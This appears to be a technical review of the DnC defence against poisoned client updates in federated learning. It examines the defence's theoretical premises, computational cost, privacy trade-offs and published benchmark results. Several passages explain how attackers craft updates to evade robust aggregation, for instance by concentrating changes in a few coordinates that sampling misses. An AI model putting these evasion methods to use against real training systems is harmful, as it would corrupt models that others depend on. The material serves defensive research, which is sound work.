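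Experiments on other rules also show that small shifts can do damage. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) hid malicious changes within the normal variation among honest clients' updates and reduced a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by 50% by controlling 20% of the clients. Karimireddy and colleagues repeated the attack with 5 of 25 clients malicious, and accuracy fell significantly under all the robust rules they tested. They did not test DnC, which resisted this attack well in its designers' own tests.

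Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, examined whether attackers keep pushing in the same direction across rounds. They tracked how often each coordinate of the malicious updates changed sign when the server used the trimmed mean on MNIST. Under one older attack, about 10% of the signs flipped from round to round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the flipping rate rose above 40%, and the model recovered. This is only a correlation, so they built an attack that keeps one random pattern of signs throughout training and weakens its updates when they appear to have been filtered. It broke all eight defences they tried, but they did not test DnC.

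Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, this cuts the variance of what honest clients send by a factor of about ten, and σ by a factor of about three, while a constant malicious push stays the same size. For DnC, the shift the printed lemma permits would fall from 1.1 to about 0.35 times the original σ. Momentum generally improved all the rules in their experiments. It requires clients that return round after round, so it suits hospitals better than phones that take part once.

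### The premises

The lemma helps a real server only if five premises hold:

- Honest updates share one distribution.
- Malicious updates also have bounded variance.
- The server knows ε, and it is below one half.
- A statement about distributions carries over to about fifty updates in a million dimensions.
- Removing outliers leads to a good model.

An attacker can violate the bound on malicious variance at will, and can violate the assumption about ε wherever fake clients are easy to create. Whether the other assumptions hold depends on the honest clients' data and the size of the model.

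The guarantee assumes that honest clients share a distribution, B. B can be a mixture of different kinds of client, but the differences between them increase σ² and therefore the required gap. Tran and colleagues tested a mild case by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding poisoned images of cars. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, because cats and dogs differed less from each other than from the poisoned images. Federated clients can differ far more, and the filter can then fail completely.

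The guarantee assumes that the malicious vectors have bounded variance. This was more plausible for backdoors, where the defender's own network produces the vectors that the filter scores. In federated learning, malicious clients choose their own vectors. If they spread these out until the variance in some direction is 100σ², the printed threshold rises from 5.5σ to 55σ, and shifts of up to 11σ fall outside the guarantee. Attackers exploit this by dividing their updates among several directions.

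Iterative filters do not need this premise. Diakonikolas and Kane show that low variance among the kept points limits the bias if nearly all the honest points remain. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proves that an iterative filter achieves the best possible error, up to a constant factor, assuming only that the honest covariance is bounded. DnC does not check the variance that remains after it discards updates, so these guarantees do not apply to it.

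The guarantee assumes that ε is known and below one half. The server chooses m, and the lemma helps little if the true number of attackers exceeds m. Xie and colleagues point out that one laptop can simulate many phones with standard emulators. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which limits fake clients but does not reveal how many registered clients are malicious.

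**Fifty updates in a million dimensions.** Tran and colleagues provide a version of the lemma for finite samples. It requires ε < 1/4, L² ≥ 10σ²/ε and a number of samples of order d log n/ε. Ignoring the unspecified constant, that is about 90 million clients for a million coordinates at ε = 0.2. (The proof applies Lemma 1 to the sample, so it also inherits the missing factor.)

With too few samples, noise determines the principal direction. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical threshold for noise that is equal in all directions: the top sample direction carries information about the true one only if the extra variance along the true direction exceeds √(d/n)σ². For fifty clients (n) and a million coordinates (d), this is about 141σ². A gap at the printed threshold adds only 4.8σ², and the gap would have to be about 30σ to add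 enough. The formula applies in the limit where n and d grow together. For fixed sizes, *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) describes a rising probability of losing the true direction instead of a sharp threshold.

A server can avoid the sampling problem by applying the lemma directly to the fifty updates, with σ² as a bound on their sample variance. But forty honest updates with total variance 100 have a variance of about 100/40 = 2.5 in some directions by chance, so σ is about 1.6 instead of 0.01. The repaired gap is then about 14, which is larger than the offset of 10 in the earlier example.

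The proof can still be adapted to that attack, because the ten malicious updates were identical and so had no variance. Step 2 gives p ≥ 9.35, which places the attackers at least 7.5 from the overall mean and at least 5.6 farther from it than the honest mean is. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 2.5/5.6² ≈ 8% of the honest clients, or three of the forty, can rank above them. If the server used all the coordinates and discarded ten clients, it would remove at least seven attackers.

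Removing unusual honest updates can make the model worse, because those updates can carry information it needs. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example of a skewed distribution, with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. Suppose many honest clients send values from this distribution, and a server running DnC assumes that 20% of clients are attackers when none are. It discards the 20% of values furthest from 1.5, most of them large, and returns about 1.31. This is only slightly closer to the mean than the median is, and it is too low in every round.

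Karimireddy and colleagues tested median-based rules without attackers on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. The rules reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean, which also discards extreme values but averages the rest, was not limited to this accuracy.

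## What it costs to compute, and what subsampling loses

A server with far fewer clients than coordinates can find the exact principal direction of the full updates in much less time than order d³, where d is the number of coordinates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have the server sample coordinates because, they argue, filters based on singular value decomposition need memory and time of order d³. For a million parameters that is 10¹⁸, far too much to repeat every round, but the estimate applies only to a slow way of finding the direction.

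The slow way is to build the d × d covariance matrix and compute all its eigenvectors. Memory grows with d², so for a million parameters the matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes each. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top eigenvector for d = 10,000 takes about 150 seconds on one processor core. If time grows with d³, a million parameters would take nearly five years.

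### Inner products instead of covariances

The filter needs only one of those million eigenvectors, and it can find it using a much smaller matrix. If the rows of Z are the n centred updates, with all d coordinates included, the covariance matrix is ZᵀZ/n. The smaller matrix is ZZᵀ, which is n × n and whose (i, j) entry is the inner product of centred updates i and j.

Let u be the unit-length top eigenvector of ZZᵀ, with ZZᵀu = λu. Multiplying both sides by Zᵀ gives ZᵀZ(Zᵀu) = λ(Zᵀu), so Zᵀu is an eigenvector of ZᵀZ with the same eigenvalue. The two matrices share all their non-zero eigenvalues, so λ is also the largest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ, and Zᵀu points along the principal direction. Dividing Zᵀu by its length, √λ, gives v.

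The server can compute the outlier scores without v. The clients' projections are Zv = ZZᵀu/√λ = √λ·u, so client i's score is λuᵢ². In the earlier round with five clients, λ is 20.02 and u is about (0.22, 0.25, 0.20, 0.22, −0.89), so the malicious client's score is 20.02 × 0.89² ≈ 16, as before.

Computing n² inner products of d coordinates each takes n²d multiplications, or 2.5 × 10⁹ for 50 clients and a million coordinates. Decomposing the resulting 50 × 50 matrix adds about 125,000. If the updates do not fit in memory together, the server can compute the inner products one block of coordinates at a time and add up the results. This gives the exact inner products, unlike the common practice of splitting updates into chunks and filtering each chunk separately.

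Krum needs the same inner products, because the squared distance between two updates is |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. Running DnC on full updates therefore takes about as much computation as running Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared DnC with Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, all of which use pairwise distances between full updates.

### Power iteration

Power iteration is faster still when there are many clients. The server starts with a random vector v, computes Zv and then Zᵀ(Zv), rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each step multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part along the principal direction grows fastest. Each step reads the updates twice and does about nd multiplications each time.

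In the earlier example with fifty clients, the variance was about 16 along the attack direction and about 2 along the directions that arose by chance. Each step therefore shrinks the unwanted parts of v about eightfold relative to the wanted part, and five steps shrink them about 30,000-fold. Convergence is slow when the two largest variances are nearly equal, but then no single direction stands out anyway.

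*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) describes a spectral filter that recomputes the principal direction up to 2m times per round. Forming the covariance matrix each time would take time of order m(nd² + d³). The version in the paper's experiments uses power iteration and takes time of order mnd log d. Choudhary and colleagues call computing the principal direction a fundamental bottleneck, but they concede in a footnote that approximate methods take only about n²d. In their CIFAR10 experiments, with n = 100 clients and d = 1.7 million parameters, n²d is 1.7 × 10¹⁰ and d³ is about 5 × 10¹⁸.

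| Method | Order | Operations for n = 50, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the full covariance matrix | d³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Decomposing the covariance matrix of b = 10,000 sampled coordinates | b³ | 10¹² |
| Inner products of full updates | n²d | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Power iteration, per reading of the updates | nd | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Inner products of 10,000 sampled coordinates | n²b | 2.5 × 10⁷ |

The method used to compute the principal direction affects the amount of work more than sampling does. Sampling 10,000 coordinates and then decomposing their covariance matrix takes 400 times as much work as computing the exact inner products of the full updates. Library routines for singular value decomposition can avoid this extra work if the programmer requests the reduced form, which omits the directions along which the updates do not vary.

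### When sampling saves time

Sampling 1% of the coordinates cuts the number of multiplications needed for the inner products by a factor of 100. At a trillion multiplications per second, a modest rate for a graphics processor, the time for 50 clients falls from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.025, a saving that hardly matters in a training round. For 5,000 clients, the top of the usual range for cross-device learning, the time falls from 25 seconds to 0.25.

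Sampling saves significant time only when a round has thousands of clients and the server computes inner products between their updates. If the server uses power iteration instead, ten steps on 5,000 full updates take about 10¹¹ multiplications, or a tenth of a second at 10¹² multiplications per second. Sampling also doesn't save memory, because the server still needs the full updates of the clients it keeps.

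### What the sample misses

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also present dimensionality reduction as a remedy for earlier rules' errors, which grow with d. But sampling coordinates makes an attack harder to detect if it is spread evenly over all of them. A 1% sample contains 1% of the squared gap between the honest and malicious means, so the gap shrinks to a tenth of its length. The noise also shrinks, but not enough to compensate.

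With 10 malicious clients among 50 and noise equal in all directions, the earlier threshold for the full updates was a gap of about 30σ. With a sample of 10,000 coordinates, the gap within the sample must be about 9.4σ, which corresponds to 94σ in the full updates. The attack in the fifty-client example has a gap of 1,000σ, so it is visible with or without subsampling.

Sampling weakens the filter more when the attack is concentrated in a few coordinates. If it is concentrated in h coordinates, a random sample of b of the d coordinates misses all h with probability about (1 − b/d)ʰ. The table uses b = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000.

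| Coordinates attacked | One draw misses all | Five draws miss all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |

Suppose the attackers in the fifty-client example spread their offset of length 10 evenly over 100 coordinates, shifting each by 1.0, or 100 standard deviations. The coordinate-wise median would easily limit the damage. DnC with one pass misses the attack in 37% of rounds and then discards ten clients more or less at random. On average, eight of the ten are honest, so the malicious share stays at 20% and the aggregate shifts by about 2.0, as much as the plain average would.

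Changing a few coordinates can be enough to ruin a model. A network that sorts images into ten classes usually has ten bias terms in its output layer, one per class, and raising one of them far enough makes the network choose that class for every image. "The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium", which introduced Bulyan, had already pointed out that a malicious update can stay close to honest ones overall while one coordinate is very large.

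The attacker does not need to know which coordinates the server will draw. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reasonably assume that the draw stays secret, and the probabilities in the table already account for that. Their adaptive attack on DnC fixes the direction of the malicious change and searches only for the best size, so it does not test attackers who choose their coordinates to evade sampling.

### Random projection

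Random projection also shortens the updates, but it mixes the coordinates instead of dropping most of them. The server multiplies every update by a k × d matrix of random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. Suppose the malicious offset is (0, 0, 0, 8). A server that samples two of the four coordinates misses it half the time. If the server projects the offset down to two numbers, using random entries of ±1/√2, each number is ±8/√2 ≈ ±5.7, and the projected offset always has length 8. For offsets with several non-zero coordinates, the length varies by chance, but with k = 4,096 the typical error in squared length is about 2%.

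In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise DnC's sampling because attacks can hide in unsampled coordinates. In their method, the server projects the updates to shorter vectors, runs a robust rule on these to get a weight for each client, and applies the weights to the full updates. They intend it for rules that weight whole updates by their distances, such as Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). It does not suit the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, because the projection mixes the coordinates and destroys the information those rules use.

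They do not apply it to spectral filters, though their guarantee would largely apply there too. The projection nearly preserves the length of every weighted sum of the updates, so it nearly preserves λ. If the largest eigenvalue is well above the second largest, it also nearly preserves u and therefore the outlier scores.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on heterogeneous data with 50 clients over 100 rounds, using four attacks and making 10% or 30% of the clients malicious. They set k = 4,096. The table gives the server's running times on CIFAR10. Maximum correntropy aggregation gives distant updates less weight.

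| Rule | Full updates, seconds | Projected updates, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 7.9–8.6 | 0.07 |
| Bulyan | 8.0–8.3 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Geometric median | 0.9–2.4 | 0.11–0.36 |
| Maximum correntropy aggregation | 0.2–1.3 | 0.14–0.34 |

Krum ran more than a hundred times faster, Bulyan about eighty times faster, and the other two rules between 1.4 and 16 times faster. Accuracy usually rose or fell by a few points. Bulyan lost more accuracy when 30% of clients were malicious, dropping from 51.1% to 43.8% in one CIFAR100 test. A single weight per client cannot reproduce Bulyan's final trimmed mean.

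The operation counts do not explain the gains for Krum. The default projection matrix is sparse, but it still has about 512 non-zero entries for each coordinate of the update. Projecting 50 updates with a million coordinates therefore takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ additions, ten times the number of multiplications in the inner products it replaces. Zuo and colleagues arrive at a cost of order nd by treating the 512 as a constant. The eight seconds for ordinary Krum probably reflect how they programmed it, so these timings are weak evidence that distances between 50 full updates are expensive. (They also write that the cost of distance-based rules grows faster than linearly with d, but their own formula for Krum, n²d, is linear.)

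The guarantee is loose at the default setting. It requires k ≥ (18/η²)(n + 2 ln(2T/δ)), where η is the relative error in squared lengths, T the number of rounds and δ the chance of failure. With 50 clients, 100 rounds and δ = 0.01, k = 4,096 gives η ≈ 0.55. The part of the error bound due to Byzantine clients then grows by a factor of (1 + η)/(1 − η) ≈ 3.5. At k = 1,024 the formula gives no guarantee, although accuracy in the tests was about the same.

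For 50 clients, exact inner products take less computation than this projection and avoid its error. Projection is more useful with many clients or repeated filtering. For example, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) combines it with power iteration to run an iterative filter in time roughly proportional to nd.

### The cost of repeated passes

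Running five passes instead of one reduces the chance of missing an attack on 100 coordinates from 0.37 to 0.007, but each pass that misses the attack discards mostly honest clients. If a pass removes exactly the ten attackers when it samples an attacked coordinate, and ten random clients otherwise, an honest client survives each pass with probability 1 − 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.926 and all five with probability 0.68. On average, 27 of the 40 honest clients remain.

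A server can avoid most of this loss by combining the sampled coordinates into one pass. One pass over 50,000 coordinates misses the attack with probability 0.006 and takes as many multiplications as five passes over 10,000 each, but it discards only ten clients. Separate passes have an advantage only if different attackers stand out in different coordinates, because a single pass projects the updates onto just one direction.

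Repeated passes can leave no clients to average once niters·c·m reaches n. With the default settings in Blades, niters·c·m reaches n whenever the server assumes that at least 20% of clients are malicious.

With 50 clients, the intersection is very unlikely to be empty by chance, but the risk is higher in small rounds. If the server draws ten clients, assumes that two are malicious, and discards two at random in each pass, five passes remove all ten in about one round in 1,600, and ten passes do so in about one round in four. An implementation needs a rule for this case, such as skipping the round or averaging the clients that survived the most passes.

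### Filtering and privacy

DnC also reduces privacy, because the server must see each client's update, and updates can reveal information about the data behind them. Secure aggregation normally hides individual updates from the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a method in which clients add random masks that cancel in the total. Suppose three clients hold 4, 5 and 6. The first two agree on a mask of 10, the first and third on 7, and the second and third on 3. In each pair, one client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. They send 4 + 10 + 7 = 21, 5 − 10 + 3 = −2 and 6 − 7 − 3 = −4. The server learns that the sum is 15, but it cannot tell from the separate messages which client is an outlier.

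*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* proposes a compromise in which the server randomly groups clients into buckets, sees only the sum of each bucket, and filters the buckets. One malicious client contaminates its whole bucket. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, about 36% of buckets of two are contaminated. With buckets of four, the share rises to about 60%, so the filter no longer has an honest majority. In the paper's experiments with buckets of two, the bucketed filters did worse under attack than the ordinary ones.

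A second server can preserve the exact result. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) describes a protocol in which each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it and sends one to each server. The servers jointly compute the squared distances between updates. One server learns these distances and chooses which clients to keep, while the other learns only the aggregate. This protects clients only if the servers do not collude.

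He and colleagues designed the protocol for distance-based rules such as Krum, but it would also work for DnC, because the distances determine the centred inner products. If Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between updates i and j, their centred inner product is −½(Dᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + g), where rᵢ is the average of row i and g is the average of all entries. For three clients that send 0, 0 and 3, the row averages are 3, 3 and 6, and g is 4. The third client's inner product with itself is −½(0 − 6 − 6 + 4) = 4, the square of its update's distance of 2 from the mean.

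He and colleagues put the overhead at less than a factor of two. That is about right for the clients' uploads, since each client sends two vectors instead of one, but the traffic between the servers is heavier. In the protocol as written, the servers exchange two masked vectors for every pair of clients. With 50 clients and a million coordinates, that is about 2.5 billion numbers in each direction per round. Sampling 10,000 coordinates would reduce this to 25 million, so subsampling helps more here than on an ordinary server.

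Other cryptographic methods have a similar problem. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, note that distances and comparisons take a lot of computation on encrypted or secret-shared values. Their method instead lets the server see the updates and proves to outsiders that the server filtered them correctly.

Clients can also hide their updates with noise. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, each pair of clients agrees on random noise that one adds and the other subtracts, and the server runs its spectral filter on the noisy updates. Most of the noise cancels in the average, but if the server discards a client, the noise that client shared with the remaining clients no longer cancels. For the same level of privacy, the leading term of the paper's error bound is about m + 1 times what a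 trusted server could achieve, where m is the number of malicious clients, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 malicious clients among 50, the factor is 11, compared with 50 if every client adds its noise independently.

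## Measured resistance when clients hold similar data

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC on IID data with 20% of the clients malicious, and none of the attacks they tried lowered its accuracy by more than 6.3 percentage points. The best earlier rule lost 32.5 points on the same task. Other groups later tested DnC with different data and attacks, and one attack reduced its accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

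### How the test attacks work

In most of the attacks, every malicious client sends the same update, the honest mean plus γp, where p is a fixed direction and γ determines how far the update moves along it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used three directions. The first is opposite to the honest mean. The second moves every coordinate by the same amount, against the sign of the honest mean in that coordinate. The third lowers each coordinate in proportion to the standard deviation of the honest clients' values, so it moves most where those clients disagree most.

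The attacks differ mainly in how they set γ. In the earlier example, ten of the fifty clients are malicious, each honest update is about 10 from the honest mean, and honest updates are about 14.1 from one another. The attacks would work in this example as follows.

- LIE, the attack from "A Little Is Enough", moves each coordinate by z honest standard deviations, where z is a small number that depends on how many clients there are and how many are malicious. If z is 0.5, the offset is 0.005 in each coordinate and 5 overall.
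- Fang, which takes its name from the first author of a 2020 paper, pushes against the sign of the honest mean. It starts with a large offset and halves it until Krum selects a malicious update.
- Min-Max uses the largest offset at which no malicious update is further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, this offset is about 10.
- Min-Sum limits the sum of a malicious update's squared distances to the honest updates. The sum may not exceed the highest such sum for an honest update. This sum depends only on an update's distance from the honest mean, so malicious updates can be as far out as the furthest honest one, which is again about 10.

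Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter of the last two attacks, but in this example they are practically the same. Both amount to the attack from the first section, which defeated all the older aggregation rules.

Of the attacks above, only Fang needs knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tailored an attack to each rule. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they chose the γ that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. Against Krum, they looked for the largest offset at which it still selects a malicious update, and against Multi-Krum, the largest offset at which it selects all the malicious updates.

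In the example, a malicious update with offset L has a Krum score of 29 × (100 + L²) and an honest one has a score of 7,600, so Krum selects a malicious update as long as L is below the limit of about 12.7. If Fang starts at 16, it halves the offset once and stops at 8. The tailored attack keeps searching, trying 16, 12, 14, 13 and 12.5 as it closes in on 12.7.

The printed search procedure works only if the starting value is well chosen. Its first step is a quarter of the starting value and each later step is half the previous one, so it can only reach offsets between 0.5 and 1.5 times the starting value. Starting from 32, it would never get down to 16 and would find no offset that Krum accepts.

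### The adaptive attack on DnC

The adaptive attack applies the same search to DnC to find the largest γ at which every malicious client passes the filter. The attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest updates, but not which coordinates the server will draw.

In the fifty-client example, an offset of length L adds 0.16L² to the variance along its direction, while chance produces directions with a variance of about 2. The two are equal at L ≈ 3.5. DnC discards all ten malicious clients when L is larger than this, because the principal direction then follows the offset. For smaller offsets, the principal direction follows noise in the honest updates. The malicious updates then have projections near zero, so DnC keeps all ten and discards ten honest clients instead.

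The search therefore stops near 3.5. Ten of the 40 remaining clients are malicious, so the aggregate shifts by about 3.5/4 ≈ 0.9. An attacker can make Krum return an update shifted by 12.7. If the offset is spread evenly over all coordinates, sampling some of them does not change the limit, because the noise and the offset shrink in the same proportion.

An offset of 3.5 is 350σ, far above the threshold of about 30σ given earlier for full updates. That threshold assumes that malicious updates are as noisy as honest ones, but here they are ten identical copies with no noise. Noise would make the attack easier to detect. The honest updates contribute a variance of about 2 in many directions, and noisy malicious updates would have a similar variance in every direction, including that of their common offset. Even a small offset would then make that direction the one with the most variance.

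### Results when every client takes part

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used three datasets. CIFAR10 and MNIST are image datasets with ten classes each, and Purchase is a set of shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features and 100 classes. They divided the data among the clients as follows.

| Data and model | Clients | Training examples per client | Rounds | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
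| CIFAR10, Alexnet | 50 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 67.6% |
| CIFAR10, VGG11 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 75.5% |
| Purchase, fully connected network | 80 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 92.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 100 | 600 | 500 | 96.2% |

In each case 20% of the clients were malicious, and the attacker knew every honest update. DnC made one pass over b = 10,000 coordinates with c = 1. The layer sizes imply about 407,000 parameters for the MNIST network and 718,000 for the Purchase network, so DnC sampled about 2.5% and 1.4% of their coordinates.

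The next table gives the attack impact on DnC in percentage points. The last row gives the accuracy lost by the earlier rule that remained most accurate under its own worst attack.

| Attack | CIFAR10, Alexnet | CIFAR10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LIE | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Min-Max | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Min-Sum | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
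| Best attack tailored to another rule | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Adaptive attack on DnC | 6.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Worst attack on the best earlier rule | 36.8 | 32.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because each rule was tested against an attack designed for it. On CIFAR10, the best earlier rule was Multi-Krum, whose accuracy fell to 30.8% with Alexnet and 42.9% with VGG11, while DnC kept 61.5% and 69.2%.

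DnC's lead was much smaller on the other two datasets. The best earlier rule there was adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which computes a weighted average of the updates and discards those whose angle to it is unusual. AFA kept at least 88.3% accuracy on Purchase and 94.0% on MNIST, compared with 90.2% and 94.3% for DnC. AFA's true worst case may be lower, since the attack on it assumed that all clients had equal weights, while AFA changes the weights over time. But AFA lost 47.0 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 with Alexnet, so DnC was the only rule that did well on all three datasets.

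Each figure is an average of three runs, reported without the spread between them, which can be several points. On CIFAR10 with Alexnet, Min-Max reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy by 27.8 points when the attacker knew the honest updates and by 31.7 when it did not, a difference Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance. DnC's lead on CIFAR10 is far too large to be due to chance, but its 0.3-point lead on MNIST is little evidence of an advantage there.

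Several numbers in the paper's text are wrong or flattering to DnC:

- For Alexnet, the text subtracts 32.5 from 67.6 and gets 30.8. The number to subtract is 36.8.
- For VGG11, it describes the rise from 43.0% to 69.2% as an increase of about 150%. The increase is 61%.
- For MNIST, it gives the best earlier accuracy as 90.7%, which combines the median's accuracy without an attack with AFA's loss under attack. AFA's own figure is 94.0%.
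- The introduction gives the earlier rules' losses as 11.6 points on Purchase and 4.4 on MNIST. Those are the median's losses, and AFA lost only 3.4 and 2.5.
- The abstract describes DnC as 2.5 to 12 times more resilient. The ratios of the worst losses in the table run from 1.3 to 6.0.

One error instead makes DnC look worse. For the Fang attack on Purchase, the original table compares DnC's accuracy loss of 0.8 points with a loss of only 0.2 for an earlier rule, the median. The median started from a lower accuracy and ended at 87.2%, while DnC ended at 91.2%.

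### Results with ten clients per round

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated the CIFAR10 tests with ten of the 50 clients drawn in each round. The adaptive attack again hurt DnC the most, but it lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points with Alexnet and 4.1 with VGG11. No other attack lowered it by more than 2.0 points.

The best earlier rule in this setting was the trimmed mean, which lost 14.0 points of accuracy with Alexnet and 8.7 with VGG11. Its worst accuracy was about 51% with Alexnet and 63% with VGG11, compared with 61.2% and 68.0% for DnC. DnC's lead shrank mainly because the attacks did less damage to the older rules.

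They attribute the smaller damage to rounds in which the server happens to draw few malicious clients, which let the model recover. But if the server assumed two malicious clients per round (20% of ten), about 31% of rounds contained more than two, so DnC could not have discarded every malicious client in those rounds. Its small losses suggest that these rounds did little lasting harm, at least under the attacks tested.

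### Which malicious updates got through

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also recorded the share of malicious clients that DnC kept during training and the gap between the malicious and honest means. On CIFAR10 with Alexnet, DnC effectively removed the malicious updates under every attack except the adaptive one, whose updates passed the filter because they stayed close to the honest mean. On MNIST, updates from the Fang and Min-Sum attacks also passed the filter, with very small gaps.

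They conclude that DnC keeps many malicious updates if and only if the gap is small, but one of their own results contradicts this. On MNIST, LIE partly evaded the filter even though the gap was large, yet it reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. They suspect that LIE pushed in a harmless direction, since the standard-deviation direction works poorly on MNIST. If so, the filter only partly explains why the loss was so small.

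The measurements also do not test the separation lemma, because the plots compare the gap with the length of the honest mean instead of with σ. (The text describes the plotted quantity as a ratio of lengths, but the formula squares both. A value of 0.25 therefore means a gap half as long as the honest mean. If DnC kept all ten malicious clients out of fifty, that gap would shift the aggregate by an eighth of the honest mean's length.)

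The adaptive attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by 6.1 points, about twice as much as most of the attacks that DnC filtered out, though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call its shift "insufficient to poison" the model.

### How far the 2021 evidence goes

These experiments show that DnC resists attackers who all push in one direction when honest clients hold similar data and the server knows how many attackers there are. In the tests where every client took part, m equaled the number of attackers, the malicious share was always 20%, and DnC made only one pass.

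The adaptive attack gives only a lower limit on the damage an informed attacker could do, because it searches only along a fixed direction. The damage varies widely with the direction chosen. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10 with Alexnet, the standard-deviation direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while the other two directions lowered it by 14.2 and 16.3. On MNIST, pushing opposite to the honest mean raised Krum's accuracy by 4.7 points, while the sign direction lowered it by 24.1.

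An attacker can choose among the three directions by simulating the attack first. With 20 malicious clients on MNIST, for example, the attacker simulates a small federation of 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, tries each direction, and uses the most damaging one in the real federation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the directions ranked the same in the simulation and the real federation. They left the search for the best possible direction to later work. Malicious clients can also split among several directions, which the adaptive attack does not try.

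Attack impact could also hide some damage, because it compares the best model from any round of training with the best model from a run without attackers. If a model peaked at 65% accuracy in round 900 and then collapsed to 20% by round 1,200, the impact would be only 2.6 points, measured against 67.6% without attackers. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), a study of attackers who do not communicate with each other, instead averages accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, which would show the collapse.

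The 2021 measure is reasonable when the operator has clean validation data, because they could save the best model and avoid the loss. It is less suited to detecting small shifts that add up over many rounds, the kind DnC is most likely to let through. The measure does not obviously favour DnC, because all the rules in the comparison were scored the same way.

### Later tests with untargeted attacks

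Zhao, Shi and colleagues tested DnC and twelve other rules on a larger federation in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026). For CIFAR10, they used 1,000 clients and drew 100 in each of 2,000 rounds. Clients made several training passes over their own data before sending an update, whereas in the 2021 experiments they sent a single gradient. The global model was ResNet18, which is larger and more accurate than Alexnet.

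The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR10, converted from the paper's error rates. Random guessing would give 10%, and the best rules in the full comparison reached about 89%.

| Attack | DnC | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.9% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| LIE | 51.2% | 16.5% | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| Min-Max | 76.8% | 10.0% | 88.7% | 28.3% |
| Min-Sum | 85.2% | 24.3% | 25.4% | 26.6% |
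| ByzMean | 59.8% | 10.0% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| FedPerturb | 42.8% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| BAPerturb | 15.4% | 54.4% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

DnC did far better than the other three rules under LIE, Min-Sum and ByzMean (an attack aimed mainly at the plain average), which agrees with the 2021 ranking. But accuracy fell much more than it did in 2021. Assuming DnC would have reached about 89% without an attack, LIE lowered its accuracy by nearly 40 points, compared with 3.0 in 2021.

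The cause of the difference is unclear because much else changed too. Zhao and colleagues varied how similar their clients' data were, but they do not report the similarity used for this table, the share of malicious clients, or their DnC settings. Heterogeneous data alone could explain large losses. In 2021, DnC lost 79.3 points to a single attack on FEMNIST, whose clients differ strongly. There is also reason to be cautious about individual entries, since the median kept 88.7% under Min-Max but only 25.4% under Min-Sum, a similar attack.

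Under FedPerturb, which changes only a small number of carefully chosen parameters, DnC's accuracy fell to 42.8%, while Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all stayed above 86%. DnC's coordinate sampling would produce this pattern, since a random sample often misses an attack on a few coordinates. On MNIST, DnC was also slightly less accurate than those three rules, at 96.5% compared with 98.4% to 98.7%.

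Sampling may not fully explain DnC's drop in accuracy, because Bulyan uses every coordinate and its accuracy still fell to 28.0% on CIFAR10. Rerunning DnC on all the coordinates would test this. If its accuracy recovered, sampling would be the cause.

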